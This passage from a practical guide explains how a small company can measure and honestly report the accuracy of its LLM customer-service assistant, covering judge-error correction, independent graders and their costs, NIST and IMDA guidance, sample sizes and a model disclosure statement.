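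The same could happen to the company after a model change. Suppose the new model's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge accepts 70% of them instead of 50%, and true accuracy falls from 91.8% to 90%. The judge would report 96.1%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 94.1%, so accuracy would appear to have improved. The company has to measure the error rates again for each new model, and after any prompt change that alters the style of the answers.

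Another method needs only a random hand-graded sample. The company starts with the accuracy people found in the sample, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the replies and its pass rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction can be close to zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged. Fiedler found that this approach worked better with weak judges. For a company of ten, it is simplest to use the judge on development cases and have people grade the sealed set.

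### Who else could do the grading

The customer-service employee doesn't tune the prompt but still works for the company. A test's independence depends on who writes the cases, who sees them, who runs the system, who grades the output and who decides whether to publish, and an outsider can take over some of these roles. The table uses assumed hourly rates of $40 for staff, $100 for a domain expert and $150 for a testing firm.

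| Grader | Cost per opening | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague outside the team | 30 hours, or $1,200 | Engineers grading their own work | The company's interest in a good score |
| Peer company, in exchange for the same service | 30 hours of staff time in return, plus a data agreement | Pressure from colleagues and managers | Limited knowledge of the company's policies, and a temptation to return favours |
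| Hired domain expert | 25 hours, or $2,500 | Mistakes that only a specialist would notice | The company's control over cases and publication |
| Testing firm | 50 to 100 hours, or $7,500 to $15,000 | The company's control over running and grading, and some blind spots in its choice of cases | The client's control over publication, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Shared sector test | Depends on the organiser | The company's choice of cases, and differences in method between competitors | A distribution gap if its own customers ask different questions |

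The hours for a testing firm come from AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), which paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI products with 16 specialist testers. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. Because these hours include both sides' work, the dollar figures assume that the firm does and bills all of it. The foundation reports no fees. Most testers used a few hundred cases, about as many as in this design, and 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

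One participant, Changi General Hospital in Singapore, tested software that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The testing firm, Softserve, used the hospital's historical records, which needed some new annotation, and a designated medical practitioner took part. Softserve compared the software's final recommendations with an expert's. It also checked the facts the software had extracted, and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see if they led to the same recommendation. A small clinic could copy this step, because ordinary code can do much of the checking once an expert has supplied the correct facts.

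Another participant, Checkmate, runs a service that checks suspected scams and online claims. Its tester, Advai, tried to trick the service into labelling fraudulent messages as genuine. A random sample of ordinary requests would rarely include such attempts. The organisers did not ask for any participant's results, so the pilot is good evidence of what testing involves but not of how much it improved the products.

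Public programmes can lower the cost of testing. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, evaluated its own product under an incubator programme run by Meta, with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. It had not known where to begin, but it identified incorrect emissions figures as its main risk by listing common uses and what could go wrong in each. IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines and a testing firm on the airline's search assistant, and Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* sets out the method for others to reuse.

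Shared tests are less developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme called AITE, which tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will first focus on models that process both images and text. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. Even then, a test of general models wouldn't cover the company's prompt, help pages or refund rules.

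### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft guidance for organisations that run their own tests. The draft, NIST AI 800-2, was released in January 2026 for technical staff at deployers as well as model developers. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's own document builds on the draft but leaves out how to construct a new evaluation and how to interpret the results, both of which a small deployer has to do.

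NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. The company needs to estimate the second, because it cares about its 300 cases only as a sample of future conversations. Running the same cases again would do little to narrow the ±3 points.

In August 2026, NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems by their effects in real use (NIST, 2026). *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes it as a draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. This is closer to what the company needs than a standard benchmark.

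IMDA gives the most specific advice on test size, recommending at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These minimums are meant to ensure coverage, but they give only a rough estimate of accuracy. At 92% accuracy, the margin of error is ±7.5 points with 50 randomly chosen cases and ±3.8 with 200.

### When the design doesn't fit

A clinic whose assistant handles 60 conversations a month would need five months to collect 300. It can instead grade every conversation after a release, since these are all fresh cases. Two months would give 120 conversations and a margin of error of about five points. Patients would see mistakes before the clinic does, so a member of staff should approve the replies until enough have passed.

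A company that hasn't launched its product has no conversations to sample, but it may have old emails and call records in which people answered the same questions. If it has none, it can generate cases. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar advise against directly asking a language model for test questions, because the results tend to be generic and repetitive. They suggest choosing a few dimensions, such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and whether the issue is new, and writing 20 combinations by hand. A model can then produce more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each one into a question. These cases can reveal failures but not how common they will be, so the company shouldn't publish an accuracy figure until it has replaced them with real conversations.

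Rare but serious errors need a different approach. If the assistant shows one customer another customer's bill once in 3,000 conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 90% chance of missing it. Larger samples soon become impractical. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation mistakenly state that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

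The company should therefore make such errors hard to commit. Its software can give the assistant access only to the records of the customer who is logged in, and it can require an employee's approval for large refunds. Someone should then try to get around these limits. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for the most serious harms, meaning that a single failure blocks the release. The company should report the results of these tests separately, because a few dozen of them would barely affect the average.

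Privacy rules may prevent employees from reading customers' conversations. Husain and Shankar recommend first looking for real data that the team may inspect, for example from customers who agree to share it. Otherwise, people who already have access, such as clinicians who use a medical tool, can check answers as part of their normal work. A third option is to remove or change personal details, but someone has to check the edited conversations because redaction software misses some details and an edit can alter the problem being tested. The last resort is to invent conversations.

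If only some customers consent, the published result should state what share did, since they may ask different questions from the rest. NIST's AI centre is working with OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems when the data can't be shared, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. That work may lead to better technical options.

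Finally, 300 cases may be too few to answer the company's question. The company would need about 2,550 cases for each version, if it tested them on separate samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 92% to 94%. To choose between two prompts, it can run both on the same development cases and study the differences. For a more precise public figure, an employee can grade 25 random live conversations every week, which takes about two hours. After a year, the company would have 1,300 grades and a margin of ±1.5 points. That figure would cover the whole year and several versions of the assistant.

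### A model statement

A company that follows this design could publish the following statement, again with invented numbers:

> The 20 November 2026 version of the billing assistant gave a correct and complete reply in 276 of 300 test cases (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 95%). The cases are a random sample of English-language conversations from October 2026, and the engineers who write the assistant's instructions have not seen them. The company has opened this test twice. On 3 November, an earlier version passed 264 cases, and the company did not release it because the pass mark, chosen before the first opening, was 270. One of the company's customer-service employees graded all the replies. A second company employee independently graded 60 of them and agreed on 57. No outside organisation has checked the result. The test leaves out conversations in other languages and those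 with attachments, which together make up 6% of traffic. It measures single replies, so the share of whole conversations without an error is probably lower. It is also too small to measure rare errors. In a separate test, employees tried 50 times to obtain another customer's data and failed each time. The result applies to the language model in use on 20 November, and the company will repeat the test when its supplier changes that model.
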